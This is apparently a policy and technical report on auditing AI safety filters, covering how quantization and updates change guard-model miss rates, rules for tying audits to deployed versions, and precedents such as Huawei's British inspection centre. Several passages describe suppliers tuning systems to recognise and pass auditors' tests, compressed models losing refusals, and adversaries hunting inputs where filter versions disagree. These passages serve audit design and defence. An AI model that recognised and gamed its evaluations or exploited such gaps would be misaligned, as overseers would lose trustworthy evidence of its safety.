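
If the two versions disagree on 0.05% of requests (D) and 0.1% of requests are harmful (P), their miss rates can differ by at most 50 percentage points. A million requests would include 1,000 harmful ones and 500 disagreements. If the reference version misses 100 harmful requests, and all 500 disagreements are harmful requests that only the production version misses, the production version misses 600. Its miss rate is 60% instead of 10%, even though the two versions agree on 99.95% of requests. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the production version could have any miss rate at the same level of agreement.

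The false alarm rate can change much less than the miss rate because harmless requests make up nearly all the traffic. The two versions' false alarm rates can differ by at most D/(1 − P), or about 0.05 percentage points here. High agreement on live traffic is therefore good evidence that users will see about as many wrongful blocks as before, but weak evidence about misses.

In the worst case, every disagreement is on a harmful request, but ordinary rounding is unlikely to cause that. Harmful requests tend to score closer to the threshold than harmless ones, so their decisions probably flip more often. But even if each were 50 times as likely to flip, 99.95% agreement would mean the versions disagreed on only about 2.4% of harmful requests. A fault that affects a particular kind of harm could come much closer to the worst case. For example, if someone accidentally deleted the biological weapons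 section from the policy text, nearly all the new disagreements would be on harmful requests.

If 0.1% of requests are harmful (P = 0.1%), overall agreement alone guarantees that the two versions' miss rates are within one percentage point only if the versions disagree on no more than 10 requests in a million. It is usually easier to compare them directly on a set of harmful items, where their miss rates can't differ by more than their disagreement rate.

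### How many harmful items are enough

If an auditor tests both versions on n harmful items and finds no disagreements, the true disagreement rate may still be above zero. Suppose it is q. The chance of seeing none in n independent items is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is a 95% upper limit: if the true rate were any higher, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no disagreements.

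With 300 harmful items the limit is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. A single disagreement raises the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of harmful items. If 100 of the million live requests in a shadow run were harmful, the limit would be 3% at best, and only if someone had identified all 100.

The rule assumes the items are a random sample of the harmful requests the auditor cares about, which prepared test sets seldom are. If a set consists of 40 rewordings of each of 25 requests, it has 1,000 items, but each version of the filter may treat all 40 rewordings of a request alike. The effective sample size could then be much closer to 25, which would put the limit near 12% instead of 0.3%. A limit calculated from an English test set also doesn't apply to requests in Thai.

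Neither the D/P limit nor the 3/n rule covers inputs that an adversary chooses, because both concern shares of a given population of requests, and an adversary looks for the requests on which the versions disagree. Suppose they disagree on one harmful request in 10,000. An auditor who tested 3,000 harmful requests at random would have about a 74% chance of seeing no disagreement. Someone who found one such request could send it repeatedly and share it with others, making it far more than one in 10,000 of the harmful requests the filter receives.

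### The same model under different arithmetic

Zhang and Chu, of the University of Toronto and McMaster University, measured how much arithmetic alone can change an audit's results. They studied fairness audits rather than safety filters, but the setting is similar because a model scores each record, a fixed threshold turns the score into a decision, and the auditor calculates rates from the decisions. Their two language models also produce scores as a guard model does, by comparing the raw numbers for two label words.

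The records came from four public data sets on income, employment status, mortgage approval and hospital readmission within 30 days. Zhang and Chu scored them with three types of conventional model and two open language models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct (4 billion parameters) and Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion). They fixed the thresholds before scoring any test record, used chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple, and ran nearly every configuration at least twice.

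They divided the changes into two tiers. In Tier 1, only the arithmetic changed, and the stored weights stayed byte-for-byte identical. One setting, strict FP32, does every calculation in standard 32-bit precision. Another, TF32, is a faster mode on NVIDIA chips that keeps only about three significant digits of the numbers it multiplies. Some widely used software turns TF32 on by default.

Tier 2 covered configurations that companies commonly deploy, which use 16-bit numbers (BF16) or 8-bit numbers (in formats such as FP8). These configurations can also round the weights and use different serving software, so Zhang and Chu attribute Tier 2 effects to the whole configuration and not to arithmetic alone.

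The smaller language model made 204,204 decisions under each configuration. These are the results on NVIDIA's H100 chip, compared with a 64-bit reference. The BF16 and FP8 rows used vLLM, a popular program for serving language models:

| Configuration | Decisions changed | Share changed | Cost per million decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict FP32 | 0 | 0% | $42.49 |
| TF32 | 41 | 0.02% | $9.81 |
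| BF16 | 448 | 0.22% | $12.93 |
| FP8 | 3,654 | 1.79% | $12.40 |

Strict FP32 also changed no decisions on the two other chips that Zhang and Chu tried, so an exact match is possible. But it cost more than three times as much as FP8, so a company that filters every request has a strong reason to choose FP8.

TF32 changed 39 decisions on the RTX 4090, another NVIDIA chip. That is almost as many as on the H100, but the changes often affected different people. Only 38% of the records whose decisions changed on either chip changed on both. Two servers can therefore disagree with the reference version at nearly the same rate and still disagree with each other.

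An error can also flip decisions far from the threshold. Every TF32 flip was within 0.082 of the threshold, measured as the gap between the two raw numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, that corresponds to scores between about 0.48 and 0.52. Under FP8, the farthest flip was 8.36 away, which would correspond to a score of 0.9998. The phishing classifier's first conversion left confident cases unchanged, but an auditor can't assume that will always happen.

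The employment data give a real example of how agreement rates can mislead. At its fixed threshold, the smaller model selected only 0.094% of the 75,763 people, or about 71. FP8 changed 67 decisions, almost as many as the number of people selected, yet the two configurations agreed on 99.91% of people. Zhang and Chu call this threshold a poor one for the task because about 45% of the people were employed. However, safety filters often do flag only a tiny share of their inputs.

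#### A failed audit that became a pass

Tier 1 changes flipped individual decisions but no audit verdict in the tests Zhang and Chu planned in advance. When they later weighted the records to represent the surveyed population, TF32 changed one verdict by moving a gap from 0.04999 to just over the limit of 0.05.

The Tier 2 configurations changed some verdicts. The clearest case was the larger model's classification of 20,000 people by employment status. It selected 45% of them under strict FP32 and 54% under FP8, a net increase of about 1,900 people. The serving software accounted for little of the increase, because BF16 in the same software selected 46%. The errors under FP8 evidently went mostly in one direction, as they would if every score had risen by the same amount.

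Zhang and Chu audited these decisions for differences between men and women, with a tolerance of 0.05. The demographic-parity gap, which is the difference in the share selected, fell from 0.0567 under strict FP32 to 0.0417 under FP8. The equalized-odds gap, which is the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, fell from 0.0515 to 0.0394. The FP8 configuration therefore passed an audit that the strict FP32 reference failed.

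The verdicts warrant caution because the reference's 95% sampling intervals, 0.043 to 0.070 for demographic parity and 0.033 to 0.070 for equalized odds, both include 0.05. Another sample of people could therefore have changed the verdicts without any change in precision. The fall in the demographic-parity gap was larger than sampling error would explain, but the fall in the equalized-odds gap was not.

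When Zhang and Chu made FP8 select the same number of people as the reference, it failed demographic parity again, at 0.0541. With survey weights, the reference already passed equalized odds, and the change in demographic parity was no longer distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the audit result depends on the configuration, but say they have not shown FP8 to be fairer.

Zhang and Chu say that ordinary precision changes do not routinely reverse audit conclusions. No configuration changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment regulation and the only official criterion in the study. At the thresholds fixed in advance, whenever a configuration changed a pass-or-fail verdict, the sampling interval included the limit. In an exploratory analysis with a different threshold, however, FP8 passed an equalized-odds test even though the reference's interval, 0.065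 to 0.081, was entirely above the limit.

If an auditor measures a miss rate of 4.8% on 500 harmful items, the filter passes a 5% limit. A small numerical change could turn this pass into a fail, but the pass was already weak evidence because the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 3% to 7%. A measured miss rate of 1% on the same items would leave much more room for both sampling error and numerical changes.

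Repeating a test doesn't reveal this kind of difference. When Zhang and Chu reran the larger model's FP8 configuration, it reproduced its scores bit for bit and still disagreed with the reference. They recommend that the auditor list the acceptable configurations before scoring, test all of them and report the range of results. If the company chose the list, it could pick whichever configuration passed.

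### Guard models before and after compression

Guard models have been tested less systematically, but some developers publish results from before and after compression. Red Hat AI compressed Llama Guard 4, Meta's open guard model with 12 billion parameters, by storing most of its weights in 4 bits. It then compared the two versions on 39 test sets. Average recall fell from 57.1% to 56.3%, so the average miss rate rose from 42.9% to 43.7%.

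The miss rate changed more on some test sets than it did on average. It rose most on a set of stereotypes, from 58.1% to 63.0%, and fell on a set of controversial requests, from 57.5% to 55.0%. The choice of test set mattered far more than compression, with the original model's recall ranging from 6% to 97% across sets.

Red Hat AI doesn't list false alarm rates, but it reports recall and F1, a score that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are really harmful). Precision can be calculated from these two figures and gives some indication of false alarms. On OpenAI's moderation test set, recall fell from 78.7% to 78.0%, while precision rose from about 70% to 71%. Several other sets show the same pattern, which is what a slightly higher threshold would produce.

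With FP8 instead of 4-bit weights, Red Hat AI found no loss in average recall, which rose from 57.1% to 57.3%. Individual decisions still changed, as recall rose from 49.5% to 52.1% on one set and fell from 70% to 68% on another. Many decisions can flip in both directions without changing the average.

Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, report both kinds of error for a guard model that runs on a phone. It checks each action that an AI agent proposes to take, such as sending money, and can block it. Their test had 290 points at which an action would do harm, along with 210 harmless tasks. The false alarm rate here is the share of harmless tasks that the guard interrupted at least once. They trained one version to reason at length and another to reason briefly:

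| Guard model and format | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False alarm rate before | False alarm rate after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4, FP8 | 42.9% | 42.7% | not listed | not listed |
| Llama Guard 4, 4-bit weights | 42.9% | 43.7% | not listed | not listed |
| MobileGrail, long reasoning, 8-bit | 19.0% | 18.3% | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| MobileGrail, long reasoning, 4-bit | 19.0% | 22.1% | 14.3% | 10.5% |
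| MobileGrail, short reasoning, 8-bit | 17.9% | 18.3% | 18.1% | 14.8% |
| MobileGrail, short reasoning, 4-bit | 17.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 14.3% |

In three of the four MobileGrail comparisons, the compressed guard missed more and raised fewer false alarms. But the largest increase in misses, from 19.0% to 22.1%, was only nine more out of 290. The original also ran on a workstation graphics card, while the compressed versions ran in different software on a phone chip, so compression was not the only change.

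The choice of measure also affects how serious the change looks. Zhang and colleagues say that compression lowered "effective intervention", which counts harmful actions that the guard both judged unsafe and blocked, by at most 1.4 percentage points. For the 4-bit version with long reasoning, this measure fell by 0.4 points, while the share of harmful actions that the guard allowed rose by 3.1 points. The difference comes from actions that the original guard blocked without judging them unsafe.

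Wang and Li report that OpenGuardrails kept over 98% of its benchmark accuracy when they compressed its model from 14 billion parameters to 3.3 billion. But a filter's accuracy can stay the same while it misses more harmful content, if it also raises fewer false alarms. In a test set with 100 harmful and 900 harmless items, ten more misses and ten fewer false alarms would leave accuracy unchanged and raise the miss rate by 10 percentage points.

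Compression had essentially no effect on the chat model Beam's own refusals. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in BF16, 89.7% in FP8 and 88.5% in a 4-bit format. Its compliance with harmless requests stayed between 81.5% and 82.1%. The report attributes any apparent gains from compression to random variation between runs.

Other chat models did far worse. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) examined 11 versions of open models with 4-bit weights. In seven of them, refusal rates fell by about 12 to 68 percentage points while measures of general text quality held up. The largest drop was in a one-billion-parameter Llama model whose text-quality score rose by 8 points, so engineers who checked only that score would have approved it. These were small models whose refusals came from their own training, so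 the losses may not carry over to guard models.

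## Must the audited version be identical to the deployed one?

Some differences between two versions of a filter matter and many don't, so an audit needs a rule for which ones it tolerates. There are four main candidates:

- identity: any change to the configuration ends the audit's validity;
- equivalence: the production version must make the same decisions as the audited one, within a stated tolerance;
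- controlled change: the audit covers a declared range of configurations, and the company can move freely within it;
- process: the audit certifies how the company tests and releases filters, and so covers whatever it releases that way.

### Identity

Under the identity rule, nobody has to judge which changes matter. Engineers often get this judgment wrong, as Anthropic did when it removed a workaround that was masking a deeper bug. Comparing two hashes takes seconds and shows whether the versions are identical.

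Companies change filters much faster than anyone can audit them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its classifiers every 24 hours. A six-week audit would finish 42 versions behind. If the audited and deployed versions had to be identical, nearly every audit would be invalid nearly all the time, and users couldn't tell whether the developer had edited a comment or deleted a section of the policy.

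The audited and deployed versions also need to match in the underlying model, not just in the filter's own files. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they updated the underlying model without changing the probe or threshold, so a hash of those two would still have matched. Across two groups of nine such comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first group and two of the second, and it fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

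A common check on probes would not have detected this either. It measures how reliably harmful prompts score above harmless ones, and that measure barely changed. An update that raises every score equally leaves the ranking intact but pushes harmless prompts over the threshold. In the first group, Shire and Kim brought the false alarm rate back to about 1% by using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold. A company in that position would have to change the configuration to keep the false alarm rate the same.

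Defenders of the identity requirement can reply that a lapsed audit only means that nobody has checked the new version, which is true and useful to know. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a milder rule. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and a material change would trigger a flag or downgrade until someone reviewed it. This avoids needless lapses, but someone again has to judge which changes are material, and the field has no consensus on that yet.

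### Equivalence

Users encounter only a filter's decisions, so the deployed version can differ from the audited one if it makes the same decisions. In Zhang and Chu's precision tests, strict 32-bit arithmetic produced the same decisions on chips from three manufacturers. Requiring identical hardware would have excluded two manufacturers' chips without benefiting anyone.

However, a single numerical tolerance may not work. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of checking whether a coding service runs the AI model it advertises. An honest provider may switch off the model's reasoning or add instructions, and both change how the model behaves. Three legitimate settings moved the model's behaviour further from the default (4.6 to 13.5 standardised units) than three altered copies of the model did (1.7 to 3.1). A check with a tolerance wide enough to accept every legitimate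 setting caught none of those copies and only 26.3% of substitutes overall.

This result is less damaging for filters than it looks. Lu and colleagues wanted to identify which model was running, and large but legitimate changes in behaviour made that harder. An auditor of a filter cares about its decisions, so a large change in them matters even if the company authorised it.

The auditor should set the tolerance on harmful items, separately for each kind of harm, because overall agreement is a poor measure of misses when harmful requests are rare. If the limit is 0.5% newly missed items in each of ten categories, the auditor needs to test about 600 harmful items per category, or 6,000 in total, and find no new misses. Even then, up to 0.5% of harmful items could be newly missed, and an adversary could look for them.

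### Controlled change

A company could declare in advance that it will use one set of weights with three possible thresholds, two numerical precisions, four kinds of chip and two serving programs, which makes 48 configurations. Once the auditor has approved the range, the company can switch between them without further approval, much as some medical device makers can make pre-approved changes.

Lu and colleagues call a list of permitted configurations a "deployment contract". Their own method wrongly flagged 68.6% of honest services claiming to run one particular model when it compared them with the default configuration alone, but only 1.4% when it compared them with all nine permitted configurations. With the default alone, the average false accusation rate on the open models rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew fourfold, because a larger sample is more likely to reveal a legitimate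 difference.

A safety audit has to prove more than a check of which model is running. That check only requires one permitted configuration that fits all the evidence. To support the claim that the filter's miss rate is below 5%, an audit has to show that every permitted configuration meets that limit, because the company may use any of them.

The auditor can test all 48 configurations on the same set of harmful items. Running many tests doesn't weaken the conclusion, because if even one configuration exceeded the limit, it would still have to pass its own test by luck, and a 95% test keeps that chance below 5%. The drawbacks are more computing time and more chances for a good configuration to fail by bad luck. If nothing else changes, raising the threshold can't lower the miss rate, so the auditor can test for misses at only the highest of the three thresholds. No similar shortcut exists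 for chips or precision.

The main weakness is that companies can declare only the changes they foresee. A new kind of attack may require a fix that nobody listed. Supporters can reply that unforeseen changes are the ones an auditor should re-examine, but that leaves open what the company should do in the meantime.

### Process

Only an audit of the developer's process, rather than of one version of the filter, can stay valid through daily updates. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that releases its system only if tests put the estimated risk below a set limit. After release, the developer keeps paying experts to attack the safeguards and corrects any problem within a month. To check that deadline, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards. With illustrative inputs, risk took three months to exceed the limit. They say a month would be too slow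 for harms that take only a few days to cause.

OpenAI describes a similar process for GPT-5.6, in which it reproduces reported bypasses, mitigates them and retests. It also used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for general bypasses, and said it would continue this search during deployment.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the records such an approach needs. They include tests comparing each new configuration with the previous one, incident trends, and logs of who approved each release, all timestamped and linked to earlier versions.

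But a company can follow its process and still release a bad filter. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. Anthropic's usual checks missed the Claude Code bug, so a compliance review might have found nothing wrong.

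An auditor can partly meet this objection by testing some of the filters the process produces. Suppose a company releases a new version every day, and the auditor tests 20 of the year's versions at random. If all 20 pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the year's versions are faulty. This is useful evidence about the process, but it gives only weak assurance about the version running today.

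### What a claim has to identify

Whichever of these answers one accepts, a later reader has to be able to tell what was audited. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) use three ideas to make this requirement precise.

Resolution means finding the particular configuration that a name refers to. A software registry, for example, resolves a package's name and version number to one published file. A hosted model's name also resolves to a configuration, but the provider chooses which one and can choose differently for each request.

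A name has referential stability if it refers to the same configuration throughout the context in which people want to rely on it, such as a period, a country or a group of users. Git, a program for tracking versions of code, offers names with different degrees of stability. A commit hash always refers to the same content. A tag is supposed to stay fixed, but someone can move it. A branch name is designed to refer to the newest version, much as "our production filter" refers to whichever version is currently deployed.

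A claim is bound if the name it uses keeps referring to the same system in the context where people will use the claim, and unbound otherwise. "The filter with this hash missed 4% of these items" is bound for anyone who can check the hash. "GPT-4o refuses these requests" was unbound in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively agreeable and withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis found in their measurements that even dated model names did not identify a single server configuration.

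They argue that a safety claim needs a stable reference, but that a stable reference doesn't make the claim true. The second point is clearly right, because an auditor could record every hash correctly and still get the miss rate wrong by using unrepresentative test items.

A certificate requires the audited version to be identical to the deployed one, but an audit can still provide evidence about a different version. If each of a company's last 50 updates changed the filter's miss rate by less than half a percentage point, last month's audit is still informative about this month's filter, even if nobody can recover last month's version. This inference depends on someone having measured those 50 changes, which required stable references to the versions being compared.

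#### Claims about a whole class

A company might make a claim that covers many configurations, such as "every version with these weights and a threshold of at most 0.80 misses less than 5%". A later reader then doesn't need to recover the exact version that the auditor tested, but still needs evidence that the running filter has those weights and a threshold within that limit.

Ristea and Mavroudis's definition allows claims about a class of configurations, because it counts a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations. Such a claim can therefore be bound if the differences within the class don't affect the property in question. Equivalence and controlled change both require showing that the differences don't affect it.

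Broadening the class of filters that an audit covers can make it easier to tell which filters belong, but it also makes claims about the whole class harder to prove. Anyone can tell whether a filter belongs to the class "every filter served under this brand", for example, but no auditor can test the filters that will join it later. An audit claim about a class still needs a stable reference, though the requirement is looser than for a claim about a single version.

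### The patching problem

A company that learns of a hole in its filter should fix it at once, but the fix creates a version that nobody has audited.

Requiring the deployed filter to be identical to the audited one gives a company that wants to keep its certificate a reason to delay a fix or keep quiet about it. A simple equivalence test fails because the purpose of a fix is to change the filter's decisions. The auditor would have to count only harmful items that the old version blocked and the new one misses. A controlled-change rule works if the company declared that kind of fix in advance. A process-based audit covers the fix automatically but provides little evidence about the new version.

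FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has faced the same conflict over encryption. Federal agencies must use encryption modules that a government programme has validated, and they must also patch known vulnerabilities, but sometimes they can't do both. FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers a patched module without validation to a validated one with a known vulnerability. The exceptions include cases where other measures already contain the risk. Providers that apply the latest patches must show that updated major versions are submitted for validation within six months of release.

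FedRAMP's current rules, in *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), still accept updates to validated modules. In October 2026, FedRAMP added a note excluding new algorithms in an update, because nobody has ever validated them. A similar rule for filters might let an existing audit provisionally cover a classifier retrained to catch a new bypass, but not an added classifier for a new kind of harm.

The comparison is limited because an encryption algorithm has a correct output that automated tests can check, while a filter has no complete set of correct answers to test against. Retraining a filter to fix one failure can also cause another. A reasonable rule would therefore let the company patch immediately if it announces when the deployed filter stopped matching the audited configuration and reruns the audit's harmful items on the new version. The auditor would then review the new version by a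 fixed deadline, a step that was missing in the GPT-5.5 case.

### Does a stricter version inherit the audit?

Companies may argue that they don't need a new audit if they have only made the filter stricter. This is correct for the miss rate if the company only lowers the blocking threshold, for example from 0.80 to 0.70. The new version still blocks every message that the audited version blocked, so the miss rate can't rise and an upper limit on it carries over. The finding on false alarms doesn't, because the new version may block many more harmless messages.

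Even lowering the first threshold in a two-stage filter could increase misses. The change sends more traffic to the slower second stage, and if that stage becomes overloaded, the system may let unchecked answers through.

A retrained filter may miss harmful messages that the audited version blocked, even if its overall miss rate is lower. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a study of image classifiers, calls an item a "negative flip" if the old version got it right and the new one gets it wrong. For example, an audited filter might miss 100 of 1,000 harmful messages. If a retrained version catches 60 of those but misses 20 that the audited version blocked, the miss rate falls from 10% to 6% despite the 20 negative flips.

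Negative flips are most likely when a classifier gains new categories, such as when a company extends it to a new kind of harm. They can also affect items the old version classified confidently. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the old model's low confidence only partly explained which answers went wrong after an update, and that no other single signal predicted them on every kind of task. An auditor therefore can't find all negative flips by retesting only borderline items.

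A company can make the deployed filter at least as strict as the audited one on every input by running both versions and blocking a message if either would. This takes more computing time and adds false alarms. If each version blocks 1% of harmless messages, the two together block between 1% and 2%. But the company could fix a gap immediately and keep the audit's upper limit on misses, as long as the extra load didn't cause timeouts.

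For the same reason, Clymer and colleagues require that the tested safeguards be a "conservative proxy" for the deployed ones, meaning that they should not make the system look safer than it is. Their own example shows how easily it can become unclear whether a proxy is conservative. In deployment, the developer patches its filters every 24 hours. During testing, it also patches them whenever a tester has obtained answers to three harmful requests, so testers face more frequent patching than real users do. Clymer and colleagues consider this conservative because experts in the example judge that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong, the deployed safeguards are weaker than the tested ones.

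Extra false alarms can also undermine safety indirectly. A filter that suddenly blocks 15% of harmless messages, as Shire and Kim's worst probe would have done, will draw complaints. If the company responds by raising the threshold or exempting some customers, the audited miss rate may no longer hold.

### Honest drift and special versions

The discussion so far has assumed an honest company whose filter drifted from the audited version through ordinary maintenance. A dishonest supplier could give the auditor a special filter and deploy another, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner when their software recognised an emissions test. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler case where a provider changes its system and tunes the new one to give the expected answers to the auditor's known tests. People can also change a model's behaviour by exploiting its conversion from one format to another,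 so even an honest company could deploy a filter that behaves differently from the one it showed the auditor.

If a supplier might be deceptive, an auditor can confirm that the deployed filter is identical to the audited one only if the evidence of what is running comes from a source the supplier can't falsify, so a hash from the supplier isn't enough.

The audited and deployed versions remain equivalent in part if the auditor tests the public product through ordinary accounts and the supplier can't recognise the requests. Lu and colleagues tested whether a simple text classifier could recognise audits after seeing ten earlier ones. It recognised at least 99.6% of audits built from artificial coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of those built from real problems in the same projects that other users were working on. An auditor of a filter would similarly want test messages that resemble real traffic.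 However, Ristea and Mavroudis warn that no method based on test questions can defeat a provider that has optimised against those questions.

Controlled change does not provide protection by itself, because the auditor must still verify that the running configuration is within the declared range. The process approach is the most vulnerable because it relies heavily on the company's own records, and a company willing to prepare a special filter for the audit may well falsify those too. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests checking logs at random and protecting whistleblowers. It says that only its highest level of assurance is expected to detect hidden systems with safeguards removed, and that this level is infeasible today.

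Auditors can combine the answers. For example, they could require identical weights, test a declared range of thresholds and chips, and rely on the company's process for urgent patches until they have reviewed each patch.

| Answer | What the auditor can conclude | Evidence needed | If the supplier is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The audit's findings apply to the running filter, for the kinds of request tested | Hashes of the whole configuration, including the model if the filter reads its activations, and proof of what the servers run | Holds if the proof doesn't depend on the supplier's word |
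| Equivalence | The running filter's miss and false alarm rates are close to the audited ones | Both versions' decisions on the same harmful and harmless items, with limits for each kind of harm | Holds in part, if the supplier can't recognise the tests |
| Controlled change | Every configuration in the declared range meets the limit | Tests across the range, and proof that the running filter is in it | Holds only with independent proof of what is running |
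| Process | The company has a sound way of finding and fixing faults, though any one version may be faulty | Release records, a review of whether the process is adequate, and tests of randomly chosen versions | Fails if the auditor relies on the company's records |

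## How do other industries tie an approval to the product in use?

An auditor who wants to show that a company runs the filter it submitted needs evidence that the company can't easily fake. Regulators of telecoms equipment, voting machines, encryption, cars and medical devices have the same problem, and each has solved part of it. Most of their methods assume that the product changes slowly and that an inspector can obtain a copy of it.

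### Huawei's equipment in British networks

Britain's inspection of equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei is probably the closest precedent for a filter audit. In November 2010, under an agreement with the UK government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury to look for security weaknesses in the products it sold to British phone and broadband operators. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved their work programme. From 2014, an oversight board chaired by a senior government security official reported annually on the centre. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

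HCSEC's staff in Banbury could read Huawei's source code and test its equipment on replicas of the operators' networks. But the operators ran binaries, the machine-readable programs that Huawei's engineers in China had compiled from source code. Those binaries might have come from different source code than HCSEC had inspected, so it tried to establish binary equivalence, which means showing that the inspected source code produces the installed program. Inspectors build the program from the code they have read and compare the result with the supplier's release. The two files can differ, as long as the inspectors can explain the differences.

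HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. Huawei's staff had been sending it only the parts of the source code that covered the features British operators had bought. Huawei did not commit to providing the full code and build environments until December 2016. It redelivered the code for every product during 2017, and the Oversight Board reported in 2018 that all the new packages contained more code than the old ones, which means HCSEC had been reviewing incomplete programs for years.

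The full code was not enough, because Huawei's own engineers could not reliably build the same program twice. At the request of HCSEC and the NCSC, they examined four products from different parts of the company and found the same problem in all of them. After much work on both sides, they could build one of the four repeatably. The board expected the remaining products to follow by mid-2020, and said that until then it could offer "only limited assurance" about Huawei's equipment.

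The one success was a broadband head end, which sits at the operator's end of customers' connections. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) explains that no British operator could install the repeatable version because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. HCSEC had not finished checking the other three products.

By then it had also found out why the builds varied. Huawei's engineers compiled products on virtual machines that still contained source code and files from earlier builds. They had installed some tools several times, and some compilers could produce different programs from the same code. Components with the same version number differed significantly, and a new release sometimes included an older version of a component than the previous release had. HCSEC and the NCSC agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process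 from scratch than to keep proving equivalence one product at a time. A company that didn't know which tokeniser went into last week's safety filter would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

#### What a match would have shown

Even a perfect match would have shown only that HCSEC had read the code operators were running, not that the code was safe. The HCSEC Oversight Board made this point too. For example, it found that one version of a 4G base station's software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

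The source code could also mislead reviewers. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe versions of certain functions that copy data in memory. In some files, however, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called the unsafe one, which made the code appear to follow the rule. HCSEC also counted the calls in the compiled program and found that about 11% of those in one group went to unsafe functions. A filter's code could similarly mislead an auditor if, say, a setting called "block" only wrote a line to a log.

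#### Eight builds and five base stations

By the end of 2019, nine years after it opened, HCSEC had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds. For those builds, the NCSC could be confident that HCSEC had inspected what the operators were using. Huawei committed to providing equivalence for official releases of all the carrier products it sold in the UK from December 2020.

But the NCSC warned that equivalence was "a bespoke project". Huawei's engineers had achieved it through special work for the UK, not through their normal build process, so the NCSC had no confidence that they would maintain it. The HCSEC Oversight Board had already said that a single good build would provide no confidence in a product's long-term security.

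The same product could also differ from one operator to the next. In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators used five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station. Huawei said that all five came from a single product line, but they differed from it by extremely large patches, so HCSEC had to analyse different code for each operator. Huawei also said the product line was global, but HCSEC had no evidence for that and so could not rely on analysis done in other countries. An auditor of a filter might likewise have to analyse each version separately if a company maintained different ones for its own app, its API and two cloud partners.

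HCSEC also saw a repair create a new fault. In 2019 it found critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment. Huawei patched them within the agreed time, but the patch added a command that could switch off the product's other layers of protection. Checking only that operators had installed the patch would not have revealed that command.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) says that Huawei met the requirement for eight product builds during 2020, as expected. It doesn't say whether these were the same eight as before. The board found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. In July 2020, the government decided to remove Huawei from the UK's 5G networks by 2027, after changes to US trade rules. The NCSC was concerned that these changes would make it harder to provide enough assurance for some products.

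Almost two years after that report, the government had not published another, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. The public therefore had no official account of whether Huawei kept its commitment for releases after December 2020.

#### Was the inspection wasted?

The Strategist's *Huawei*, a commentary on the 2018 findings, argued that much of HCSEC's testing might be irrelevant to the products in use. This criticism is fair where HCSEC found nothing wrong, but less fair for the faults it found. The inspected code and the installed programs had a lot in common, so a weakness in one was probably in the other. In 2018, HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators, who could act on them without waiting for proof that the installed programs matched the inspected code.

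The same asymmetry applies to filters. If an auditor finds a way past the reference version, the company should assume that it also works on the production version until someone has checked, but the company can't assume that the production version is equally strong just because the auditor finds none.

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. HCSEC took nine years to match eight builds, even with security-cleared staff, the backing of an intelligence agency and a supplier that wanted to keep its British customers. AI companies may well have much better build systems than Huawei did, but an auditor should ask to see a repeatable build before relying on a review of source code.

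### Voting and gambling machines

In the United States, the federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting machines. It approves a complete system, with named hardware and software versions in a stated configuration. Federal certification is voluntary, but many states require it or use parts of it in their own approvals. In February 2021 the EAC adopted version 2.0 of its technical standard, the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines.

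The EAC avoids Huawei's problem by having an accredited laboratory build the software instead of the manufacturer. Under the EAC's certification manual, the laboratory performs a "trusted build", in which it uses an environment it controls to compile the source code it has reviewed, and records hashes of the resulting files. The manufacturer must also give election officials a way to check that the software on their machines matches the certified version. State and local officials can run this check when they receive a machine or before an election.

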